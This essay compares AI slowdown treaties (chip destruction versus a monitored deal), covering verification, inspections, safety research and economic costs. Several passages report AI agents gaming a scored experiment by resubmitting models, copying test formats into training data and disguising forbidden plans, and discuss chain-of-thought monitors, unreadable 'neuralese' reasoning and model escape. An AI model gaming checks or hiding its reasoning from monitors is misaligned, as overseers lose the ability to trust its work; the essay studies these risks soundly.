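Plan A treats customers differently from researchers. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says AI companies should publish basically everything about how they train their models, but people talking to ChatGPT should keep their privacy. That is sensible for most conversations, but some customers will be doing the research the deal restricts. The rules could require providers to filter out requests for help with that research, and inspectors could confirm that the filter works without reading the conversations. The filter would still need a definition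 of AI research narrow enough to allow ordinary programming.

Kokotajlo also suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. Inspectors would have to classify all work as one or the other, but an occasional mistake would matter less than under a complete ban. The 20% limit would be fairly loose for a large company. One fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 350,000 H100 chips. Running at half their peak speed, that many H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in two to three weeks.

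### Limits that avoid judging purpose

A deal could allow the remaining chips to be used only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Scher and colleagues suggest enforcing this by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, because training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than serving customers does. One full set of adjustments to a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. A connection that carries 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to send it, and a training run exchanges such adjustments many thousands of times. The same connection could carry well over a million words of text a second.

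Connection limits would make the owner's purpose mostly irrelevant, because the chips would be bad at training. The limits would have to be combined with a rule that the chips may run only approved models. Otherwise, a developer could use the chips' output to improve a model elsewhere, then run the new version on the chips. Better methods of training over slow connections would also weaken the limits, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives as a reason to restrict research on such methods.

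An inference-only rule would prevent a lot of useful work. Safety researchers could study how existing models behave, but they could not train a model to test a new safety method. A company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model could add filters or withdraw the model, but could not retrain it. Nobody could train a new model for drug discovery on those chips either. The rule would still allow a sufficiently capable model to do AI research for its users.

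A ceiling on the number of operations in a training run would let developers train any model below it. Inspectors could decide whether a declared run complied by comparing its reported number of operations with the ceiling, but they would still have to confirm that the developer had reported the run accurately and had not divided a large run into smaller ones. The treaty would also have to say whether the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count towards the total. If they did not, a developer could use a great deal of computing power to improve a model without reaching the ceiling.

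A ceiling mainly rules out large experiments. Some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, and researchers could not train new models of that kind to study them. MIRI's draft lets a technical body approve larger runs for purposes it considers safe, which would allow some of this research. But someone would then have to check what each exempted run is for.

### Inspectors inside the companies

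Choussat and Khoja think governments could enforce much finer rules immediately by sending human inspectors into the AI companies, which they call Whole-Lab Inspection. The US and China would each send inspectors to work beside employees at the other's leading companies and in their data centres. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything.

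The proposal relies on records that companies already keep. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of experiments. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power, find out what each was for, and question the people responsible. They could also have the company's own AI agents, or outside agents that the inspectors trust, search the logs for suspicious activity.

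With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked with power meters. A deal might set how long AI agents may work without supervision, how much computing power a company may use internally, or whether an AI system may start a training run. Inspectors could also check whether the tasks in a training set were meant to improve coding, medical diagnosis or resistance to misuse. Choussat and Khoja believe joint inspections of this kind could suffice for many years, while engineers develop better equipment.

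Choussat and Khoja's argument is persuasive for large projects at a company with many employees. Inspectors who can read the code and ask its author why she wrote it have a much better chance of telling safety research from capability research than any sensor does. But nobody has tried this between rival countries. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases. That precedent fits a destruction deal better than their own proposal, because the inspectors counted objects and did not have to judge what thousands of researchers were working on. Bank inspections, which they also mention, are a closer match because examiners read a bank's records, but those examiners usually work for the bank's own government.

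#### Secrecy

One objection is that each side would let its rival read its most valuable research. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak secrets. Employees change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and governments can bribe staff or break into computers. They expect that a country developing AI at full speed would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

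This reduces the harm from inspection but does not eliminate it. A spy may obtain some documents after months of effort, whereas an inspector would get complete, current ones every day. The country with the better research would also give up more, and the United States would probably see itself as that country. Baker and colleagues, who treat confidentiality as politically crucial, would give human inspectors as little raw information as possible, perhaps with volunteers working in physical isolation. Such inspectors would leak less but also know less about why an experiment took place.

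AI inspectors might eventually ease this conflict. Baker and colleagues note that operators could erase an AI system's memory after an inspection, which is impossible with a person. They say it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough. Washington and Beijing would also both have to trust the model, and there are few that both would accept.

#### Numbers and military sites

The number of inspectors need not be enormous. A dozen at each of the 96 large data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026 would come to about 1,150 people, plus those at the companies' offices. Finding suitable people might be harder, since most of those who understand frontier AI research work for the companies. Inspectors could keep the work manageable by concentrating on large jobs. OpenAI's end-2025 fleet, for example, could have run at most 1,740 jobs of 1,000 H100-equivalents each at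 one time. But they could then miss a new algorithm that somebody tested on a few chips.

The inspectors would also need a legal right to enter. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the US president could simply order such measures. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts decide disputes about property and constitutional rights. His objection applies at least as strongly to Whole-Lab Inspection, which would open more of a company's records to a foreign government.

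Choussat and Khoja write about companies and do not discuss chips that armed forces or intelligence agencies operate themselves. A government that let foreign inspectors count its missiles would still have good reason to refuse them access to its military messages and code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons would face severe political difficulties. One possible compromise would allow each side a small stock of military chips that inspectors could count but not examine. Using the AI Futures Project's figures for national shares, an allowance of 1% of the American stock at the end of 2025 would be about 176,000 H100-equivalents, as much as China would have left after destroying 90% of its chips.

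### Equipment, cost and the state of testing

Monitoring equipment could reduce the need to share secrets, but it is not ready. The AI Futures Project expects that developing the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. An initial cost of $5 billion would be about $230 for each H100-equivalent in the world at the end of 2025, less than 1% of the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

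Money is therefore a small obstacle compared with time. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that verifying rules on data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. It describes a scheme that would put verification hardware in each data centre and analyse confidential information in a separate data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues give no date. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but expect that determined governments could defeat the technical layers of verification until engineers have made substantial progress.

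Research had received little money when they wrote. They list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. Even at the upper end, this is well under 1% of the billions of dollars that the first equipment for Plan A would cost.

Engineers began to build test systems in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two. Amodo is working on a pilot, on one rack of Nvidia H200s, that combines network taps with re-running declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing is operating a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team there controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of test, because a method that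 works with an honest operator may fail against a hostile one.

Both descriptions come from the builders, and both projects are tiny compared with the data centres a treaty would cover. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build larger test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. Until someone builds one, one to two years looks like an optimistic estimate for developing equipment that two hostile governments would trust. A deal signed before such equipment exists would have to rely on human inspectors, or on rules simple enough to enforce without knowing what every chip is doing.

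### How much harder it is to verify use

Nobody has measured on a common scale how hard it is to check what chips are used for and how hard it is to check that they have been destroyed. How the two compare depends on the rule, as the table shows. Every rule in the table also requires a search for hidden chips.

| Rule | What else inspectors have to confirm | Useful work given up |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a share of the chips | That the chips are gone | Everything those chips could do |
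| Switch a share of the chips off | That they stay off | The same work, until the parties let owners switch them on again |
| Cap the chips each party owns | Nothing about their use | Whatever a larger stock could do |
| Allow only inference with approved models | That the chips run those models and do no training | All training, including for safety |
| Limit the size of training runs | The size of each large run, and that there are no undeclared ones | Large safety experiments and large specialised models |
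| Allow safety research but not capability research | The purpose of each significant project | Little, if inspectors judge well |

Greenblatt is right about rules that depend on purpose, which are harder to verify than the destruction of chips. An inspector needs a serial number, a performance test and a view of the crusher to confirm that a chip has been destroyed. Confirming that a project is safety research requires continuing access to code, records and staff. Even then, honest experts may disagree about whether the project qualifies, and better equipment would not resolve that disagreement.

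His claim also holds, though less strongly, for inference-only rules and limits on training runs. Inspectors would need to monitor working chips for years, but they would be checking physical or numerical facts. Both governments could probably begin enforcing such limits on very large projects now if they admitted inspectors to their companies. Enforcing them without revealing much about the research would take new equipment and at least another year or two. For a cap on the number of chips, the claim is mostly wrong, since inspectors don't need to know what the chips do.

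A forbidden project would not necessarily be able to continue if inspectors failed to verify what chips were used for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that known data centres should remain controllable even if dangerous projects come to need far fewer chips. The fallback, as in MIRI's draft, is for owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check. They expect the search for hidden chips, which is just as necessary under a destruction deal, to fail first. However, they assessed only technical feasibility, and a government might well refuse to switch off a data centre that its economy depended on.

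## What each deal does for safety research

The parties to a comprehensive deal accept years of inspection so that they can keep using their chips. Plan A's designers consider the most important use to be research on making AI safe, and one of them makes the case in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. Greenblatt is one of the plan's six named authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, so his preference for a comprehensive deal should not count as independent of theirs.

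### Why time alone is a poor measure

The post's main claim is that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to how much it reduces the risk of an AI takeover. A five-year slowdown could reduce that risk far more than a ten-year one if researchers used the time better.

The author thinks that solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take human researchers hundreds or thousands of years. No agreement is likely to last that long, so AI systems would have to do most of the work. Astral Codex Ten mentions tens of billions of researcher-years of work from Plan A's expert-level models. Two billion copies working for ten years would supply twenty billion.

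Researchers also have to study the right kind of AI. If the world had paused for safety research before anyone invented the transformer, researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof makes the related objection that pauses do not give researchers the most time with AI at the levels of ability that matter. He would instead adjust limits on the compute used for AI research as the situation changed, and tax the use of models above a certain ability.

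This point is a stronger objection to an early halt than to a destruction deal. The models that trigger a cull survive it, so researchers can study them. Every later generation also arrives more slowly than it otherwise would. Plan A is still better for safety research, because the parties choose the level at which to stop and can stay there for years.

The author concludes that a slowdown could do harm if it came too early or governments ran it badly. It might use up the political will for a better slowdown, or a leading country's head start, without making the world safer. The author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

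### Paying for safer methods

Some safer methods need more computing power to reach the same ability. The extra compute, or the performance a developer gives up, is called a safety tax.

The post's example is how models reason. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. People or other models can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next, which researchers call neuralese. This could be more efficient, since a list of numbers can hold much more information than a word, but nobody could read it directly.

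In a race, a developer that gave up neuralese alone would fall behind. In a verified slowdown, the parties could all ban it and make up the lost performance with more chips. If readable reasoning needed three times as much compute and the stock of chips doubled every nine months, about fourteen months of growth would cover the difference.

If 90% of AI chips were destroyed, developers would find the same loss of efficiency much harder to accept. A developer that avoided neuralese would get the performance of about 3% of its original chips, while a rival that used it would get the performance of 10%. Under the simplest destruction deal, nobody would check which method each used. Scarce chips make efficient methods more attractive, so destroying chips might push developers towards the systems that safety researchers can least understand. The parties could add a ban on neuralese, but they would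 then need inspectors who examine how models work.

### When a cull increases safety effort

A simple formula shows how much the lost AI labour matters. Let *H* be the safety work people do in a year and *a* the safety work AI systems do in a year, in the same units. If AI would otherwise become dangerous after one year, the total safety work done before then is *H* + *a*. Assume that *a* is proportional to the compute available for it.

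Now suppose the parties destroy 90% of all chips and prevent the factories from replacing them. If this slows progress fivefold, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies, people have five years instead of one. AI systems also have five years, but do only a tenth as much work in each:

Total after the cull = 5(*H* + 0.1*a*) = 5*H* + 0.5*a*

This is more than *H* + *a* as long as *a* is less than 8*H*, so a cull increases total safety effort unless AI systems already do at least eight times as much safety work as people.

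The threshold depends heavily on how much the cull slows progress, which is disputed. If progress slowed threefold, the cull would help only if *a* were below about 2.9*H*. If it slowed tenfold, people would do ten times as much safety work, and AI systems would do the same amount as before, spread over ten years. The total would be 10*H* + *a*, so the cull would help however large *a* was. The effect would be much smaller if the factories kept running. On the assumptions used earlier for new production, people would then do about a third more safety work before the danger point, and AI systems would do slightly less.

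Suppose a monitored deal also gains five years, and safety researchers keep all the compute they had. The total is then 5*H* + 5*a*, with ten times as much AI labour as after the cull. The parties could go further and move chips from capability research to safety. If safety's share of compute rose from 2% to 20%, the total would be 5*H* + 50*a*. (The 2% is only a guess, because AI companies publish little about how much of their compute goes to safety.)

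The table gives the totals in units of *H*, the safety work that people do in one year.

| AI safety work before the deal | No deal | 90% cull, no new chips | Monitored deal, same safety compute | Monitored deal, ten times the safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the human work | 1.1 | 5.05 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Equal to the human work | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 55 |
| 8 times the human work | 9 | 9 | 45 | 405 |
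| 30 times the human work | 31 | 20 | 155 | 1,505 |

The two deals are almost equally good for safety research when AI does little of that research, but the difference becomes enormous once AI does most of it. A government that expects a deal soon therefore has less reason to insist on monitoring than one that expects a deal during an intelligence explosion.

The comparison favors the monitored deal by assuming that inspectors can slow progress as much as a cull would. If developers disguised enough capability research that progress slowed only twofold, the total with unchanged safety compute would be 2*H* + 2*a*. The cull would then do better whenever *a* was less than 2*H*.

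The comparison also slightly understates what the cull could do for safety research. Each government could require its own developers to keep as many chips on safety research as before, which would raise safety's share from 2% to 20% of the remaining chips. The total would again be 5*H* + 5*a*. This would need only domestic law, since neither country would have to trust the other to do the same. But a developer that had just lost 90% of its chips and still faced the same rivals would strongly oppose such a law.

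A comprehensive deal doesn't guarantee safety research either. Under Plan A's preferred version, companies publish their training methods, so competitors could use any safety technique that one company paid to develop. The Plan A co-author acknowledges that this would remove a commercial reason to do the research, and proposes large public subsidies for it. Governments could also let a company that invents a safety technique release more capable models than its competitors for a limited time.

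Openness would help researchers outside the companies, though. The co-author estimates that if companies published their training code and methods, the wider world would have 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions. The figure would fall to 40% if only isolated auditors could see the methods and issued edited reports, and to zero under the strictest secrecy. Like the plan's other percentages, these are guesses, but more openness would surely give outsiders more of this information. A destruction deal would not require companies to tell outside researchers anything.

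### What automated researchers can already do

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how large *a* could become. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that invent and test ways to make other models behave better. They chose ten failures that public tests can already measure, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information.

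Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to another AI system, which checked it for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single H200 chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results with one another. They could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

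Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* scores each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. Scores range from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. The agents' leading method for each failure also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

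Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The people proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when the researchers gave them a human idea to start from.

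An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. A laboratory that spent equal amounts on both would get about 37 hours of AI work for every hour of human work. Even if an hour of AI work were worth only a quarter of a human hour, *a* would be about 9*H*. According to the formula above, destroying 90% of AI chips would then slightly reduce total safety effort. This calculation holds only for work like this, in which a computer can score every attempt.

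#### How many chips the work needs

The formula may overstate how much destroying chips would hurt this kind of research. The agents produced 1,601 methods. At half an hour per method, a single H200 could have done all the training in just over a month. Running the agents and scoring the models took further compute, but the experiments themselves were so small that a country could easily run them after destroying 90% of its chips.

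Other safety research would need far more computing power. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see them. Suppose each attempt to fix such a failure took 1,000 chips for two days and the agents again needed 150 attempts. With 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, the work would take about nine days. If 90% of the fleet were destroyed, it would take almost three months with 2% of the remaining chips.

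#### Using a weaker model to train a stronger one

Plan A also relies on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before Anthropic had given it most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72% of the gap.

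This is encouraging, but the researchers measured only the ten failures Sonnet was working on. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, whereas the concern for a treaty is a much more capable successor.

The researchers found that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, about 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. That evidence would disappear if developers switched to neuralese, so the safety tax matters more when AI systems do the safety research.

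### Research that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues first published their study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The change is sensible because agents can search for a better score only after somebody has decided what to measure. Anthropic had already concluded from an earlier experiment that designing good tests was becoming the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes that line of work, which asks how people can supervise models smarter than themselves.

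People also struggle to check what the agents have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes raised the score while missing the purpose of the task.

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think this problem could make automated safety research dangerous even when the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), points out that the research has to end in a judgement about whether the next model is safe. Nobody can directly test how a powerful model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to infer this from milder tests,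 and human judgement about such inferences is often unreliable.

They also have to combine many pieces of evidence, which is hard when those pieces may share the same flaws. Suppose three tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten if they share the same flaw. Copies of one AI model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a large body of research by those copies could look much stronger than it is.

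Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make such mistakes too. They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones reviewers miss. Later experiments can correct a mistaken theory in physics, but researchers who wrongly declare a very powerful AI safe may not get a second attempt.

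If they are right, adding *a* to *H* is too simple. AI agents could produce an enormous number of training methods, but people would still have to make the same few difficult judgements. Extra years would then help more than extra agents, and a cull would lose less of its value than shown in the table.

### If AI's help cannot be trusted

Scher and colleagues at MIRI take this doubt much further and reject any reliance on automated alignment research. On their view, *a* should count for little or nothing. Both deals in the calculation would then be worth 5*H*, and that might not be enough, since they warn in their draft that even a five-year pause might be too short.

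A halt of several decades would give people time to build a much larger research field. If the number of safety researchers doubled every five years, there would be sixteen times as many after twenty years, and the field would have done as much work as today's researchers would do in about 108 years. That barely reaches the lower end of the "hundreds or thousands of years" that the Plan A co-author thinks alignment might require. Anyone who accepts both that estimate and MIRI's distrust of AI researchers should want a halt far longer than a single cull could provide.

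Plan A's supporters reply that people could use AI systems without fully trusting them. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the models would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them, and people would keep attacking the security to find weaknesses. The models would first help make themselves trustworthy enough for more important work. These precautions are a reasonable answer to the fear that a model might escape, but they do much less about the problem Bowkis and colleagues raise, in which a well-guarded and well-meaning model produces research that is subtly wrong.

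Astral Codex Ten argues that a long delay also carries risks, because it leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. That would justify limiting the delay, though the blogger is thinking of delays that last decades.

### One author's odds

The Plan A co-author also estimates the chance of "a great future" in three cases:

- 95% if the parties carry out Plan A well for ten years, along the lines of the scenario.
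- 50% if harsh limits on compute slow all AI work equally for ten years, with no exception for safety research.
- 20% if there is no slowdown.

These judgements come from one person, who helped write Plan A. Kokotajlo is less optimistic about the plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, which leaves at most 85% for a great future. The 95% figure may be higher partly because it applies only if the plan is executed well.

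The middle case resembles a destruction deal in that it doesn't try to separate safety research from capability research. But it keeps compute scarce for ten years, whereas after a single cull, new chips would replace the destroyed ones within months. This makes it closer to a cull followed by strict limits on production. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Greenblatt's simpler deal, but based on these odds, it would probably be between 20% and 50%.

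The three figures allow a rough test of how reliable a comprehensive deal has to be. Suppose it has a probability *p* of working as planned and otherwise leaves the world no better off than without a slowdown. Its chance of a great future is then 0.95*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 50% when *p* is above 40%. With 85% in place of 95%, *p* would have to be above 46%. The co-author's team puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%, so Plan A would pass this test only narrowly, though the cruder slowdown could break down too. If the chips built up under Plan A made a failed deal worse than no deal, with a 10% chance of a great future instead of 20%, *p* would have to be above 47% rather than 40%.

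## What each deal costs the economy

A deal to slow AI can impose three kinds of economic loss. Owners lose the money they spent on chips they destroy. Customers lose the services those chips would have provided, just as safety researchers lose the use of them. The whole economy may also grow more slowly for a time, because better models arrive later.

A destruction deal causes all three losses. A comprehensive deal leaves owners with their chips and customers with most of their services, but it delays better models if it works as intended. By most estimates, this delay costs far more than losing the chips, though it is the hardest of the three losses to measure.

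### The price of half the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, slightly fewer than the 22 million its smuggling figures imply. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,000 each. At that price, replacing the destroyed half, 10 million H100-equivalents, would cost about $310 billion.

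That figure is probably too high, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. A buyer who waited a year might pay $240 billion for the same computing power. The replacements would cost roughly as much as Nvidia's data-centre customers spend in nine months, based on the $89 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026.

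Total spending on AI chips and data centres is larger still. Epoch AI expected it to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or 3% of US GDP. Capital spending by the companies covered in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. Much of this money pays for buildings, cooling and power supplies, which would remain if the chips were destroyed but would earn little until new ones arrived.

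Few of the destroyed chips would have paid for themselves. About two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 had arrived that year, so if companies write chips off evenly over six years, about 85% of the purchase price would still have been on their books. The cost also grows quickly with time. If the stock reaches 40–60 million H100-equivalents by December 2026, replacing half of it at the lower price would cost $480–720 billion.

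### The services those chips would have provided

Rental prices give a rough value for the work the chips do. Epoch AI cites survey prices from August 2025 of $1.30 to $1.60 per hour for an H100-equivalent. At those prices, renting 10 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost $114–140 billion.

Computing power has since become scarcer. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, beginning in October 2026, for 110,000 chips that Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. If all computing power rented at that price, a year's use of the destroyed half would cost about $390 billion, more than the chips themselves. One contract is a poor guide to the whole market, but two of Epoch AI's analysts also estimate that demand for AI models to process text is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply it grows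 three- to fourfold. Destroying half the chips would push rents up further.

How much customers lose depends on which work the chip owners give up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. If OpenAI lost half its chips, it could therefore stop all research and, for a while, serve its customers as before. If it lost 90% of them, it would lose four fifths of its capacity to serve customers even if it stopped all research.

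The world as a whole has less research to give up. The explorer's median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If each developer used half for research, their research would account for about 3.1 million. About 4 million more had left the factory but were not yet running, based on Epoch AI's assumption that installation takes three months. The table compares an equal cut with one that spares services as far as possible, in millions of H100-equivalents.

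| Chips at the end of 2025 | Before the cull | Equal 50% cut | Cut that spares services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet running | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Research at the five developers | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Services and all other uses | 12.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Total | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Even in the second case, services and other uses lose more than a fifth of their chips. Research chips and uninstalled chips could make up about 70% of those destroyed, but only if governments directed the cuts across companies. The simplest destruction deal lets each owner choose which chips to destroy. A developer in a race would want to protect its research, but it also needs paying customers to fund that research.

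Meta, by contrast, uses roughly half of its compute for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements its users see. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, so it could meet a 50% cut by abandoning frontier AI and still keep most of its income. Destroying chips might therefore leave the frontier AI race to companies that have no other use for their chips.

### Growth that comes later

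RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy that uses autonomous AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. In its simulations, the economy with agents grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster (median 2.6). These figures assume that researchers have solved the safety problem, so they are closer to an upper bound on the growth lost to a slowdown.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If a deal cut world growth by 2.6 percentage points for one year, output would be more than $2.6 trillion lower the following year, eight times the price of half the chips. Output would stay lower until faster growth made up the loss. Destroying chips but leaving the chip factories running would probably reduce growth much less, though mainly because it would delay an intelligence explosion by only a few months.

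Nobody knows how much growth is at stake. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, describe three scenarios for AI and the economy up to 2030. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. They present these scenarios as illustrations of a model rather than predictions. In the modest case, a year's delay would cost the world less than $500 billion, which is of the same order of magnitude as the value of the chips.

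*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that a pause becomes harder to defend as AI's share of growth increases. If AI can replace human labour, it will eventually drive nearly all improvement in living standards, so stopping it would be like halting technology itself. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. This is a serious argument against a long ban on new models, but it applies less to a deal that lets people keep using existing ones. A comprehensive deal would allow this, while a destruction deal would remove some of the chips those models run on.

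Financial markets might show the effect early. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) predicts interest rates of roughly 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation. Bayesian Investor expects robotics to contribute almost as much growth as before, because current AI is nearly capable enough for it and robotics would face less competition from AI training for resources. A commenter objects that the post seems to confuse the market with the economy, since money that leaves AI goes to the next-best industry. The objection has some force where investors only move their money, but a destroyed chip can't be used in any other industry.

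#### What Plan A's authors expect

Plan A predicts an economic boom even under the slowdown it proposes. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The number of expert-level AI systems would double once or twice a year, and 80,000 Hours reports that the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33.

An economy growing by 85% a year doubles in less than fourteen months. In the most extreme scenario in Jones and colleagues' paper, growth is less than a fifth of that rate, although the scenario ends in 2030. Computer programs can be copied quickly, but power stations, mines and houses take time to build. One reader of the scenario asked whether its rapid physical growth relies on several unstated assumptions that depend on each other.

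The citizen's dividend raises a similar doubt. If all eight billion people received $25,000 in 2033, the payments would total $200 trillion, nearly twice the world's present annual output. The dividend then grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy growing by 85% a year would expand only 3.4-fold in that time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by the same writer as the interest-rate forecast, largely endorses the plan's advice but places its story halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, which seems a fair way to read the growth figures too.

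80,000 Hours makes a more modest claim that is easier to accept: even if AI capabilities were frozen at today's level, AI would transform the economy as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Businesses have hardly begun to reorganise around the models they already have. A comprehensive deal would let them continue, while destroying a large share of AI chips and allowing no new ones would mean rationing the models while businesses were still learning to use them.

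### What a comprehensive deal costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Monitoring equipment would be one of the smaller expenses, at perhaps $1–10 billion a year if the world spends $1 trillion on new data centres.

Exposed trade secrets could cost more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute. If inspectors leaked the results, or competitors got them through Plan A's openness rules, investors would pay for less research. The parties want less research on capabilities, but they would also lose some work on making existing models cheaper to run.

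Limits on new models would hurt the leading developers most. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 as demand for frontier models surged, particularly for coding. Rivals could catch up under a fixed capability ceiling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar in other fields, a ceiling held for a year would probably erase most of the leaders' advantage. They would then have to cut prices, which would help customers at investors' expense.

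A deal that stopped capability research but allowed commercial services might also benefit customers at first, because developers could use the idle research chips to serve them. Based on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025, its capacity to serve customers would roughly double. During the present shortage, a comprehensive deal could make AI services cheaper for a year or two, though it would delay better ones.

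### Old warheads and old chips

In the comments under Greenblatt's post, one reader recommended START and its successor New START as possible models for a chip deal. Another called this a bad analogy because surplus warheads contribute nothing to the economy, except when their uranium is turned into reactor fuel, whereas even very old chips can do useful civilian work. Destroying chips, this reader argued, therefore does irreversible economic harm. The first reader replied that the distinction was helpful but didn't make the analogy bad, because people who had never heard of START would still learn more with the comparison than without it.

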